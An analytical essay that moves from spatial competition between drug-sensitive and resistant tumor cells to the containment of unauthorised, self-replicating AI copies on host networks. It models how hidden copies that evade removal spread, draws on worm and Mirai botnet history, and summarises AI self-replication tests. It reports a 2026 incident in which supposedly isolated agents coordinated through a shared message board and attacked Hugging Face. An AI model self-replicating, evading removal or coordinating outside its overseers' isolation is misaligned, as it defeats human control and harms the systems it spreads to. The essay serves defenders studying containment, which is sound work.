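In one patient, the last liver biopsy contained a large core of cells with the estrogen receptor, which hormone therapy targets. Small nests of cells at the invading front had lost the receptor and were dividing faster. Doe and colleagues expect hormone therapy combined with a BCL-2 inhibitor, which blocks a protein that helps cells survive, to work against the core but not against these nests.

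The nests lay among normal liver cells and activated fibroblasts, with the core behind them, so letting the core regrow during a treatment pause would do little to enclose them. This fits the prediction that resistant cells are hardest to confine at a tumor's open edge. But a single map cannot show whether the nests arose at the edge or spread there from inside the core.

In another patient, a clone with one mutation that keeps the estrogen receptor active gave way to a clone with a different mutation of the same kind between two lymph-node biopsies taken 73 days apart. Doe and colleagues caution that differences between biopsies from different sites may reflect the choice of site as well as evolution. Even if one clone did replace the other, both could grow without estrogen, so one resistant clone would have displaced another.

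By the second biopsy, the tumor cells also had more fibroblasts as neighbors, which can shelter them from a drug. *Cancer therapy resistance from a spatial‐omics perspective* (2025) describes an ovarian cancer in which chemotherapy-resistant cells gathered in areas rich in fibroblasts. The position of resistant cells may therefore reflect where they could survive treatment rather than where sensitive cells had confined them.

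Slow growth after treatment is equally hard to interpret. In *Spatiotemporal organisation of residual disease in mouse and human BRCA1-deficient mammary tumours* (2026), the surviving tumor cells were scattered in reactive connective tissue and rarely divided. The dense nests of dividing tumor cells that had filled the original tumors were gone, so crowding by those cells is unlikely to explain why the survivors rarely divided.

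A map of a tumor's clones may not show where the resistant cells are. *Spatio-temporal transcriptomics of chromothriptic SHH-medulloblastoma identifies multiple genetic clones that resist treatment* (2024) followed a patient's brain tumor transplanted into mice. Both of the tumor's main clones survived treatment and were still present when it grew back.

### Trial results and other explanations

Trials of adaptive therapy have mainly measured how long it controls cancer. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026) summarizes the single-center prostate cancer trial, in which median time to progression was 27 months, compared with 14 to 16 months in historical controls on continuous therapy. The men on adaptive therapy received about half as much drug, so a higher total dose can't explain this result, though it could explain the mouse result. But the trial was not randomized,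 and men could start the treatment cycles only after their PSA had fallen by more than half, so their tumors may have been more responsive than those of the controls. PSA also does not measure how many cells are resistant or where they are. The review describes competitive release in metastatic breast cancer as a hypothesis, not an established principle. ACTOv, a randomized trial of adaptive carboplatin in ovarian cancer, should provide a fairer comparison. Its researchers plan to track the share of resistant cells in up to 15 samples per patient, which could provide evidence of competition but not of confinement.

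Changes in blood vessels could also prolong tumor control. Strobl and colleagues cite a mouse experiment in which adaptive therapy altered the vessels of breast tumors. If gentler treatment preserves working vessels, more drug may reach the sensitive cells at the next dose and shrink the tumor more easily. The same vessels would bring oxygen to resistant cells, so this explanation, unlike competition, does not predict that resistant cells divide less often during a pause in treatment.

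Immune cells could slow resistant cells without help from sensitive ones. The ovarian experiment used nude mice, which lack normal T cells, so T cells probably did not cause its result. But patients usually have normal T cells. In one of Doe and colleagues' patients, a later biopsy had a new mutation in the receptor for interferon gamma, a signal that T cells use against tumors. The tumor had also sharply reduced its expression of genes that help T cells recognize it. A clone with such a mutation could start to expand because T cells no longer controlled it, even if the tumor cells around it stayed the same.

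### Separate metastases

Sensitive cells in the liver cannot enclose a resistant nest in bone or use up its local oxygen supply. Each metastasis has its own neighbors, blood supply and surrounding tissue, but a drug in the bloodstream reaches every metastasis on the same schedule. Strobl and colleagues left men who developed metastases out of their fit because a change in the number of tumors would have complicated the PSA record. Doctors can therefore learn little from the inferred nests about patients with several tumors.

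Blood markers can miss treatment failure in a single metastasis because they reflect the total amount of tumor. If nine of ten equal metastases shrink by half and the tenth doubles, their combined size still falls by 35 percent, so the patient appears to be responding.

The ovarian experiment included a simple version of this problem, because each mouse was injected with tumor cells in both flanks but only one tumor determined the dose. The researchers had to kill a mouse if either tumor grew too large, so the long survivors show that a dose chosen for one tumor could also control the other. But both tumors came from the same cell mixture, whereas metastases often differ from one another. In one of Doe and colleagues' patients, a cancer-driving mutation in the gene *PIK3CA* appeared in only one of the biopsies.

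Maximum-dose treatment is not necessarily the better choice for patients with several metastases. Strobl and colleagues cite a model by Benzekry and Hahnfeldt in which frequent low doses controlled metastatic disease better than aggressive treatment. Basing the schedule on the fastest-growing metastasis might keep doctors from being falsely reassured by a falling total tumor burden, but it could remove too many sensitive cells from the other metastases.

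### What to measure in a patient

Repeated blood tests could provide evidence of competition. LiqCNA, a method developed by the ovarian cancer researchers, estimates the resistant share from gains and losses of DNA segments in tumor DNA circulating in the blood. In five patients, faster growth of the estimated resistant population was associated with higher CA125 levels, the usual blood marker for ovarian cancer. If resistant cells repeatedly grew more slowly during pauses in treatment and faster during treatment, competition would be a likely cause. But a well-mixed tumor could produce the same pattern, and a blood sample combines DNA from every metastasis.

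Measuring the confinement of resistant cells requires tissue samples, and biopsies are hard to repeat. One solution is to study patients who already need surgery. If pausing the drug was safe, doctors could randomly assign these patients to continue it until the operation or to stop it several weeks beforehand. Pathologists would then mark resistant cells, sensitive cells, dividing cells, immune cells and blood vessels in the removed tumors.

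Resistant cells at the borders of nests would be the most useful to compare, because those in the core may hardly divide under either schedule. If sensitive cells physically block resistant cells, border cells packed against sensitive cells should divide less often than border cells next to a gap, even at the same distance from a blood vessel and with similar numbers of immune cells nearby. Fewer border cells should also divide after a pause in treatment than after continuous treatment. If sensitive cells instead use up resources, division should depend more on the number of active sensitive cells between the nest and its nearest vessel than on direct contact. If only overall density matters, resistant cells should slow down by about the same amount throughout the tumor.

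## How the network of hosts would change containment of AI copies

In a tumor, a cell's neighbors are the cells that touch it. The neighbors of a running copy of an AI system are the machines on which it can start another copy, and these change with passwords, permissions and network settings. If each copy can reach only a few machines, other copies could confine it much as sensitive cells confine a resistant nest, but they could hardly confine it if it can reach thousands.

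### From tumor to host network

A *host* is a machine or account able to run a copy of the system. The *host network* is the set of hosts and the routes by which a copy on one can start a copy on another. Suppose that copies are spreading without permission, and that defenders can find and remove some of them (detectable copies) but not others (hidden copies). The parts of the tumor then correspond to parts of the network:

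| Tumor | Host network |
|---|---|
| Cell | Running copy |
| Lattice site | Host |
| Adjacent site | Host that a copy can reach directly |
| Drug | Removal of detectable copies |
| Sensitive cell | Detectable copy |
| Resistant cell | Hidden copy, which escapes removal |
| Adaptive therapy | Removal that pauses while many detectable copies still occupy hosts |

Nobody appears to have published this argument for AI, so it is an extrapolation from tumors and from theories of how diseases and mutations spread through networks. *thought cancer in autonomous swarms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, already applies the cancer analogy to swarms of robots and drones. It lists ways one machine could go wrong, such as a corrupted blueprint for replicating itself. This section is about what happens later, when two kinds of copy need the same hosts.

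### What blocking requires

Physical blocking would work on a host network only under three conditions:

1. A host can run a limited number of copies, and the copies already there use up the room.
2. A new copy can start only on a host that an existing copy can reach.
3. A new copy cannot displace one that is already running.

Copies of an AI may not crowd each other out or be limited to nearby hosts in the way tumor cells are. A copy that needs all of a machine's memory leaves no room for another, but a smaller copy might. In the simulations of Masud and colleagues, adaptive therapy gained far less time when each site could hold two cells. The routes between hosts can also change while copies are spreading. A copy that obtains one password may gain access to hundreds of hosts at once, whereas a cell cannot acquire new neighbors at a distance.

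Ordinary malware is already known to displace other malware. *Winner Takes All*, a study of competing viruses, products and ideas by Prakash, Beutel and colleagues, mentions that clever virus writers make their code remove most other viruses from a victim's disk. Copies of the same AI system, however, might not compete at all. Even closely related cells take space from each other, but a detectable AI copy could shut itself down to make room for a hidden one if both pursued the same goal.

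Detectable copies might also turn into hidden ones. *Evolution of mutating pathogens in networked populations* (2025) points out that real epidemics are likely to produce more than two variants, because mutations arise at random as a disease spreads. If copies changed similarly, the detectable copies occupying the hosts would also produce new hidden copies, just as sensitive cells can produce resistant ones.

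### Four neighbors or a hundred

Suppose all three conditions hold and copies occupy 95 percent of hosts at random. If a hidden copy has four neighboring hosts, the chance that all four are full is 81 percent (0.95⁴), so it has a free neighbor about 19 percent of the time. If it has 100 neighbors, the chance that all are full is 0.6 percent (0.95¹⁰⁰), so it has a free neighbor over 99 percent of the time. To confine a copy with 100 neighbors as often as one with four, the other copies would have to fill 99.8 percent of hosts.

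Extra room on each host has the same effect as extra links. If each of four neighboring hosts can run eight copies, there are 32 places to try. If copies fill 95 percent of places, at least one of the 32 is free 81 percent of the time.

The pattern of links matters as well as their number. On a lattice where each site has four links, a 10 by 10 block has 400 link ends. The 180 links inside the block use 360 of them, which leaves 40 links to the sites around it. Suppose 100 hidden copies are instead on connected hosts that also have four links each, but whose links branch like a tree, without loops. Joining these hosts takes 99 links, which use 198 of the 400 ends and leave 202 links leading outward.

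Enclosing the branching cluster would therefore take 202 detectable copies instead of 40. The hidden copies also block each other less. In the block, 64 of the 100 cells have only relatives as neighbors, but in the branching cluster at most 32 copies do. The difference in outward links grows with size. A block of 10,000 has 400, and a branching cluster of 10,000 has 20,002. Because the branching cluster's outward links increase roughly in proportion to its size, it could grow exponentially in an empty network. In the tumor simulations, much of the containment came from resistant cells blocking each other, and a branching network would remove most of that effect.

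A branching network also shortens the distances between hosts. On a square lattice, the descendants of one copy need 707 steps from host to host to reach a million hosts. On a branching network with four links per host, they need 12 steps, and with 100 links per host, they can reach almost a million hosts in three.

### Random networks

A large network with links placed at random has few short loops, so from any one host it looks much like the branching cluster. Newman, in *Threshold effects for two pathogens spreading on a network*, works out when a second disease can spread through such a network after a first has left some people dead or immune. The second disease needs the remaining people to form a connected network of their own. If the links are completely random, they do so only when

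average number of links × share of hosts still free > 1.

With 5 percent of hosts free, this product is 0.2 for four links per host and 5 for 100 links. In the network with four links per host, a hidden copy might find a free host beside it, but its descendants would soon have no free hosts within reach. In the network with 100, they could spread through a large part of the free hosts if the chance of a copy crossing any given link is above one in five.

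More links also help whichever copies arrive first to fill the network. In Newman's equations, when people have four links on average, a first disease shuts out every later one if its chance of crossing a link is above 46 percent. When they have 100 links, that chance only has to be above 4.7 percent. If nobody removed them, detectable copies could therefore keep hidden copies from spreading through a densely linked network. But with 100 links per host, hidden copies could spread once slightly more than 1 percent of hosts were free. With four links, defenders could free almost a quarter of the hosts at random before that happened.

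### Networks with hubs

Many networks have a few *hubs*, hosts with far more links than the rest. In the networks of this kind that Newman analyzes, a single disease can spread no matter how rarely it crosses a link, because it soon reaches a hub. A second disease can spread only if it crosses links often enough, because the first has usually infected the hubs already.

A star network is an extreme example, with one central host linked to 99 others that have no links among themselves. A detectable copy on the central host confines a hidden copy on any of the others, even if every remaining host is empty. If defenders remove the detectable copy, the hidden one can occupy the central host and then spread to all the others. In a tumor, each sensitive cell at the edge of a nest blocks only the few sites around it. In a network with hubs, containment may depend on a small number of copies, and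 defenders who started with the most important machines would remove those copies first.

### When hosts change hands

The calculations so far assume that an occupied host stays occupied. Biologists have studied populations in which every position is always full but occupants keep replacing each other. In the *Moran process*, individuals reproduce one at a time, fitter ones more often, and each offspring replaces a neighbor.

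If every position has the same total weight of links, as on a grid that wraps around at its edges, the arrangement doesn't affect a mutant's chance of taking over. This result is the *isothermal theorem*. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* explains that if a mutant is *r* times as fit as the residents, the number of mutants is always *r* times as likely to rise as to fall, wherever the mutants are. The shape of their territory changes how many links lie along its border, but each of those links can carry a replacement in either direction. Starting from one mutant among *N* individuals, the chance of taking over is

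(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ).

A single copy with a 10 percent advantage in a population of 100 has about a 9 percent chance of taking over, both on a grid where each host has four neighbors and in a fully connected network. So if copies can displace each other, surrounding the advantaged copy gives no lasting protection, though it may slow the takeover.

Hidden copies differ from detectable ones mainly in how often defenders remove them. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015), in *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*, study a process closer to this case, in which an individual dies and a neighbor's offspring then fills the gap. They prove that the theorem still holds if mutants differ from residents in their death rate, but not if they differ in their birth rate. Here *r* would be the removal rate of detectable copies divided by that of hidden ones. In a large network,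 a hidden copy that defenders remove half as often as a detectable one would have about a 50 percent chance of taking over, and one that they remove a tenth as often would have about a 90 percent chance. A hidden copy that they never removed would be certain to take over eventually.

Removing copies opens hosts, and over time hidden copies gain more hosts than they lose, without needing to displace other copies. When removal pauses, *r* returns to 1 and hidden copies stop gaining hosts on average, which is the reason to pause. The model assumes that a neighbor refills each opened host immediately, so it doesn't describe a network that defenders have mostly emptied.

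Hubs make these predictions less reliable. On a large star, according to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*, an advantage of *r* can work like an advantage of *r*², which would raise the 9 percent chance to about 17 percent. A mutant takes far longer to take over structures that amplify an advantage even more. But *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* reports that the same star can weaken selection if individuals die before others replace them. The mutant's starting position matters too. Knowing only that a host network has hubs is therefore not enough to tell whether they would help hidden copies.

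### A fully connected network can run out of hosts

Dense links make enclosure impossible without making hosts unlimited. In a fully connected network, Prakash and colleagues describe the number of hosts *I*₁ that one virus holds by

d*I*₁/d*t* = *β*₁(*N* − *I*₁ − *I*₂)*I*₁ − *δ*₁*I*₁,

where *N* is the number of hosts, *I*₂ is the number that a competing virus holds, *β*₁ is the rate at which an infected host infects each free one, and *δ*₁ is the rate at which infected hosts recover. This is logistic growth with deaths, the same form as the equations for a well-mixed tumor. Only the total number of free hosts matters.

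Suppose a hidden copy would start six others during its lifetime in an empty network. If copies occupy 95 percent of hosts, it starts only 0.3 on average, so its descendants die out, even though it is directly linked to every free host. This is the same kind of containment as in the stirred bacteria of Hansen and colleagues. The equation assumes that copies waste attempts on full hosts. If they could quickly check which hosts were free, containment would be weaker, and growth would slow only when the free hosts ran out.

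Removal can reverse the outcome. Let the *strength* of a type be the average number of copies that one copy would start in an empty network before it stopped running. A type on its own settles when each copy replaces itself once on average, so a type with strength 20 leaves a twentieth of the hosts free, or 5 percent. If hiding makes copies spread 10 percent more slowly, hidden copies have a strength of 18. They need 5.6 percent of hosts to be free to sustain themselves, so they slowly decline when only 5 percent are. If defenders then double the rate at which detectable copies stop running, the strength of those copies falls to 10. They now need 10 percent of hosts to be free, while the hidden copies can grow until only 5.6 percent are free. The hidden copies take over and the detectable ones disappear, so competitive release can happen without any enclosure.

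Prakash and colleagues prove that the stronger type, if its strength is above 1, eventually eliminates the weaker one on any connected network. Strength is *β*/*δ* multiplied by a number that measures how well the network spreads anything. That number is 4 if every host has four links and 100 if every host has 100. Both types have the same multiplier, so the links affect whether a type can survive alone but not which one wins. They also simulated the contest on a map of 3,995 internet networks with 15,420 links between them. With strengths of 6 and 4, the weaker type died out, though it could have survived alone.

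The proof assumes that two viruses cannot share a host and that all hosts respond identically to a given virus. *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (Ye et al., 2021) constructs networks of any finite size on which either virus can win, depending on where each starts. The winner could also depend on starting positions in a host network whose machines have different defenses, and detectable copies that arrived early might then occupy it permanently.

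### How long a head start lasts

An early lead can also matter when one type spreads faster everywhere. *Competing epidemics on complex networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2011) models two diseases that spread at the same time, where catching either one leaves a person immune to both. For AI copies, this immunity is like defenders repairing a host's security after removing a copy, so that no copy can return.

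Suppose detectable copies start with a lead of *A* to 1 but grow at only *β* times the rate of hidden copies. (This *β* is a ratio of growth rates, not the infection rate above.) While both types grow exponentially, hidden copies catch up when each type has reached

*A*^(1/(1 − *β*))

hosts. With a lead of 10 to 1 and a *β* of 0.9, that is 10 billion hosts. In any smaller network, the detectable copies would run out of new hosts while still ahead, and could shut the hidden copies out. With a *β* of 0.5, hidden copies catch up when each type has only 100 hosts.

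Removal lowers *β*, so aggressive early removal could waste a lead that would otherwise have been decisive. Removal is still better if it can reach every copy before hidden ones appear, just as the maximum dose is better when a cure is possible.

Chance also matters while copies are few. Karrer and Newman note that random variation can easily change the size of a young epidemic by a factor of two or more. In their simulations, which had up to a million people, the slower disease sometimes won when the two growth rates were close. Larger starting populations reduce this randomness, but the initial numbers still matter. The review *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) describes a model by Miller in which the outcome depends on how many carriers each disease has at the start.

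### Rare long jumps

A few long routes can undermine confinement even if nearly all the others are local. *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal* (Hallatschek and Fisher, 2014) models a favorable mutation that spreads across a lattice mostly by short steps and occasionally by long jumps. A jump can start a separate cluster, which grows and produces its own jumps until the clusters merge.

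In two dimensions, they let the chance of a jump to any particular site at distance *r* fall in proportion to 1/*r*^(2 + *μ*), so that a smaller *μ* means more long jumps. When *μ* is above 3, the occupied region expands at a constant speed, like a packed nest. Between 2 and 3, its radius eventually grows as

*t*^(1/(*μ* − 2)).

At a *μ* of 2.5, the radius grows as the square of time and the number of occupied sites grows as the fourth power. Below 2, growth is faster than any power of time but slower than exponential.

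At a *μ* of 2.5, the delay before the acceleration begins is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency of long jumps, so making these jumps ten times rarer makes the delay about a hundred times longer. Slowing the growth of each cluster also postpones the acceleration, but once it begins, the growth law hardly depends on how fast individual clusters grow. By analogy, closing long routes would give defenders more lasting protection than slowing hidden copies within each part of the network.

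Long jumps may spread AI copies less effectively on a nearly full host network than they spread mutants in Hallatschek and Fisher's model, where a mutant can take over any site it reaches. If copies cannot displace each other and occupy 95 percent of hosts at random, a jump to a random host succeeds about once in 20 attempts, and most hosts near the new copy are already occupied. Jumps become more useful during removal, which frees hosts across the network.

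Some copies may also be unable to survive alone. *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015) explains that long jumps do not accelerate spread under a strong Allee effect, because isolated founders die out. An AI system too large for one machine would face a similar obstacle, since a new copy would need several hosts at once.

Limiting how long each host can pass on copies would also help. In Hallatschek and Fisher's analysis, if infected hosts soon become immune, spread returns to a constant speed when *μ* is above 2, because the interior of the occupied region no longer sends out jumps. Removing hidden copies without identifying them, for example by regularly resetting every machine, might have this effect if the reset also closed the route they had used to enter.

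### Clusters joined by few links

Having few links between clusters of hosts can contain hidden copies even when there are no detectable copies to compete with them. Suppose two clusters of 1,000 hosts each are joined by a single link, which a copy takes an average of 100 days to cross. Hidden copies might fill the first cluster within hours, but having 1,000 copies there would not shorten the wait, because only the copy at the end of the link can cross it. With 50 such links, the average wait would be two days.

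A detectable copy at either end of the single link would block it completely, and removing that copy could let the hidden ones through. Defenders could avoid this by cutting the link before removing any copies.

Many weak links are a much less effective barrier. Prakash and colleagues simulated two clusters of 500 hosts, with every host linked to every host in the other cluster at a hundredth of the strength of the links inside. Together, these 250,000 links let a fully infected cluster infect the other as fast as five infected hosts inside it would. The stronger virus took over both clusters. The researchers suggest that a very narrow bridge could let a weaker competitor survive for a long time by slowing the contest.

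One-way routes can set a firmer limit. In a chain of 100 hosts where each can start copies only on the next, a hidden copy on the 60th host can reach at most 40 others, however fast it spreads. Doctors have no comparable control over a tumor, since they cannot choose which cells touch. Defenders who control the routes between hosts may be able to confine hidden copies while removing every detectable one, in which case they would not need to leave detectable copies running as a barrier.

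## What real computer networks and AI replication tests show

Physical blocking works only when each host has limited room, competitors have limited reach, and newcomers cannot displace the occupants. Malicious programs have competed for computers for more than twenty years, and these conditions have rarely held. The fastest programs could reach almost every vulnerable machine, and many programs removed their rivals. Tests of AI systems have measured whether a model can copy itself, but not whether other copies could stop it.

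### Worms that could reach almost any machine

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Two versions of the Code Red worm of July 2001 show how much a worm's spread depends on its reach. Both looked for vulnerable web servers by trying a list of random internet addresses. In the first version, every infected computer generated the same list, so each new copy tried addresses that earlier copies had already tried. In the second, each computer generated its own list. According to CAIDA, a group that measures internet traffic, this small change had a major effect. The second version infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, and at its peak it infected over 2,000 new machines a minute.

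*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) gives Code Red's early doubling time as 37 minutes, so each copy found a new victim about every 53 minutes. At that rate, the second version would have grown from one copy to about 75,000 infected machines in ten hours. If all copies had instead worked through a shared list at the same speed, only the first would ever have tried a new address, and it would have found about 11 victims in that time. Its descendants would have been like cells inside a packed nest, surrounded only by relatives.

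The Slammer worm of January 2003 also chose addresses at random. *Inside the Slammer Worm* explains that this kind of search eventually finds every susceptible host. The worm spread too quickly for people to respond. An infected machine could reach any vulnerable machine directly, so the host network was fully connected. A rival could stop such a worm only by occupying or repairing nearly all of the vulnerable machines.

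Email worms had a more limited reach. Mydoom, which appeared in 2004, mailed itself to addresses it found on infected computers, so it mostly reached people its victims knew or had written to. Even so, an ordinary address book can hold a hundred names, and a mailing list can act as a hub. An email worm doesn't fill a computer either, so several can run on the same machine. Defenders could block the worm at mail servers without touching the infected computers.

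Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by trying common factory passwords. It turned them into a *botnet*, a set of infected machines that an operator controls remotely. Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that it infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and then kept between 200,000 and 300,000 infected. They counted only devices trying at least five addresses a second. At that rate, 250,000 devices would make 4.5 billion attempts an hour, or about one for every address on the internet at the time.

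The set of hosts Mirai could reach also changed. In late November, some versions began using a flaw in home routers, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000. It fell again after at least one large internet provider repaired its customers' routers.

### Programs that removed their rivals

A camera or router could have held more than one malicious program, but Mirai shut down competing infections, including other versions of itself, and closed the service through which it had entered. It excluded competitors more by blocking them than by using up the device's capacity. This protection ended when the device restarted, because restarting erased Mirai and left the device as vulnerable as before.

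After Mirai's source code became public at the end of September 2016, other people released their own versions. Records from one large US internet provider suggest that the original botnet was dominant until early October and that newer ones had overtaken it by mid-October.

Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, followed this competition with 7,500 decoy devices, which recorded 300 million attempted infections. He tracked 39 variants competing for about 200,000 devices. Devices often passed from one variant to another, either because a device restarted and another variant reached it first or because a rival took it over directly. A botnet that made most of the infection attempts would probably infect most of the restarted devices. If defenders suppressed that botnet, its rivals would infect more of them, even though no botnet had enclosed another.

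Griffioen also found, in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators did not keep starting new infections. On average, then, each infected device led to fewer than one new infection. Competition may have contributed to this, since the variants were spreading among devices that rivals already held. But the result also suggests that defenders could end the spread by stopping the operators' servers, without help from competitors.

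The Welchia worm entered computers through the same Windows flaw as the Blaster worm, whose numbers had at first doubled every nine minutes. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, reports that Welchia tried to remove Blaster and install Microsoft's patch, but also made computers unstable. A successful repair would have closed the flaw to both worms, yet Blaster was still infecting computers a year later.

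A second version, Welchia.B, removed Mydoom. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) notes that Welchia.B appeared on 12 February 2004, the day Mydoom.A was programmed to stop spreading. Any decline in Mydoom after that date would therefore be little evidence of Welchia.B's effect.

### Tests of AI self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on the skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on these tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings. In December 2025, AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, but newer models may do better.

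AISI tests each skill separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench, using simulated payment and cloud services where possible. A model that fails some tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine the skills. If replication took ten independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, only about 1 attempt in 165 would succeed, though a model that could retry failed steps would do better.

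*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) instead tested the whole process and reports that some systems completed it. It calls this crossing a "red line", whereas earlier evaluations had found that models lacked the planning and persistence to do it. The result doesn't contradict AISI's judgment, because a model that completes the process in a prepared test may still be unable to obtain machines from owners who are trying to stop it.

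*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades models on persistence (keeping a copy running) as well as replication. Persistence matters for blocking because a detectable copy that disappears whenever its host restarts, as Mirai did, would repeatedly leave room for a hidden copy.

None of these tests involved AI copies competing for hosts. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that AISI had found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behavior of this kind. The evidence on competition therefore comes from malware, which is much smaller than a large AI model and can run on far more machines.

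### What a large model needs from a host

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. It would take 13 *accelerators*, the specialized chips that run such models, to hold them if each chip had 80 gigabytes. Servers often hold eight, so the model would need two servers. At an assumed $3 per accelerator per hour, renting all 16 would cost about $35,000 a month. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and could run on many laptops.

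A large model would therefore have far fewer possible hosts than Mirai did, which makes it more plausible that copies could run out of hosts. But copies of the same model may not exclude each other from a server. Once the parameters are in memory, a server can use them to run many conversations or agents at once, and each one needs extra memory only for its own text. The two servers in the example have 280 gigabytes left over, which is enough for 56 agents at 5 gigabytes each, but not for a second model of the same size.

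A detectable copy that controlled the servers could refuse to share them with a hidden one. There would be enough memory for both, so whether the hidden copy was blocked would depend on the detectable copy's behavior, whereas sensitive tumor cells take up space however they behave.

Some copies might not need the model's parameters, because an agent can run on a cheap computer and send requests to a model that a company runs elsewhere. The agent's host is then an account, limited by the company's usage rules and the money to pay the bill. One account doesn't usually prevent someone from opening another, so copies would do little to block each other physically. They would compete only if they drew on the same funds or if the company ran short of computing capacity, which is closer to resource depletion than to blocking. However, the company would be a hub that every copy depended on, and it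 could cut off the copies it identified without having to leave competitors in place to suppress them.

### Agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate

Defenders may also be wrong about which copies can reach each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 made contact through a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

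These agents had no links in the intended network. The board let any of the 1,200 communicate with any other, creating about 719,000 possible pairs. Because the board was a hub, removing it would have cut most of these links at once, but the agents also used other, less important boards. More than 50 agents had joined the main board within a few hours of its first message.

The board carried messages and files, and nothing indicates that agents used it to start copies of themselves. OpenAI had launched them, so they had no need to compete for hosts. The incident is therefore evidence about connectivity rather than blocking. It suggests that the number of neighbors a copy has may be hard to know in advance, and the earlier estimates of confinement depend on that number.

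### Whether to leave detectable copies running

Some people have argued that competition between botnets is useful. Slides from SIDN Labs, an internet research group, quote Damian Menscher, who co-wrote the Mirai study and thought Mirai was especially dangerous because it had eliminated other botnets. He would prefer that many operators each control a small share of the devices. The argument is most persuasive for devices that nobody can repair. Antonakakis and colleagues note that Mirai's hosts were spread across many legal jurisdictions and often had no good way to receive security updates. If defenders removed a detectable program from such a device, a hidden one could take its place.

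But detectable copies also do harm. Mirai's botnets launched more than 15,000 attacks while they were fighting each other for devices. Suppose each detectable copy does harm *h* per day and each hidden copy does harm *H*. If defenders remove the detectable copies, they manage to close a share *p* of the vacated hosts, and hidden copies take the rest. Leaving the detectable copies in place does less harm only when

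*H*/*h* > 1/(1 − *p*).

A hidden copy only has to be more harmful than a detectable one if defenders can't close any of the hosts, but more than ten times as harmful if they can close 90 percent. A hidden copy might do more harm in the long run because it is harder to remove later, but the required difference grows quickly as defenders can close more hosts.

Mirai's decline suggests that defenders can sometimes close most of them. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5 percent. Across all networks, Mirai lost about 233,000 devices and gained only 10,500. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators took action. Their count included the many variants that searched for hosts the same way as Mirai, so those variants had not simply taken over the vacated devices, though the count could have missed unrelated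 programs that had.

Shutting down a botnet's control servers is less reliable, because the devices remain vulnerable. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes a March 2026 operation against the botnets Aisuru and Kimwolf. Only 9 percent of Aisuru's reported control addresses remained active afterward, but within four months its reported infrastructure had grown to more than twice its earlier size. Kimwolf reportedly split into more than 20 competing botnets. Menscher preferred this outcome, but it left defenders with more than 20 operators to track.

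Botnets competed because their operators wanted the same devices for themselves. Copies of one AI system might have no such reason to compete. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found agents forming teams with exact duplicates that had the same task. Some agents also took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, so that the group could learn from them. Detectable copies that cooperated like this might help hidden ones find new hosts. In that case, defenders who had left the detectable copies running as a barrier would have made the hidden ones harder to contain.

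A defender with access to a host can also repair it or reserve its memory for a harmless program, whereas a doctor can't fill the gaps in a tumor with harmless cells. Weaver and Ellis describe several people's proposals for worms that would make such repairs automatically, but Welchia shows that these worms can cause damage too.
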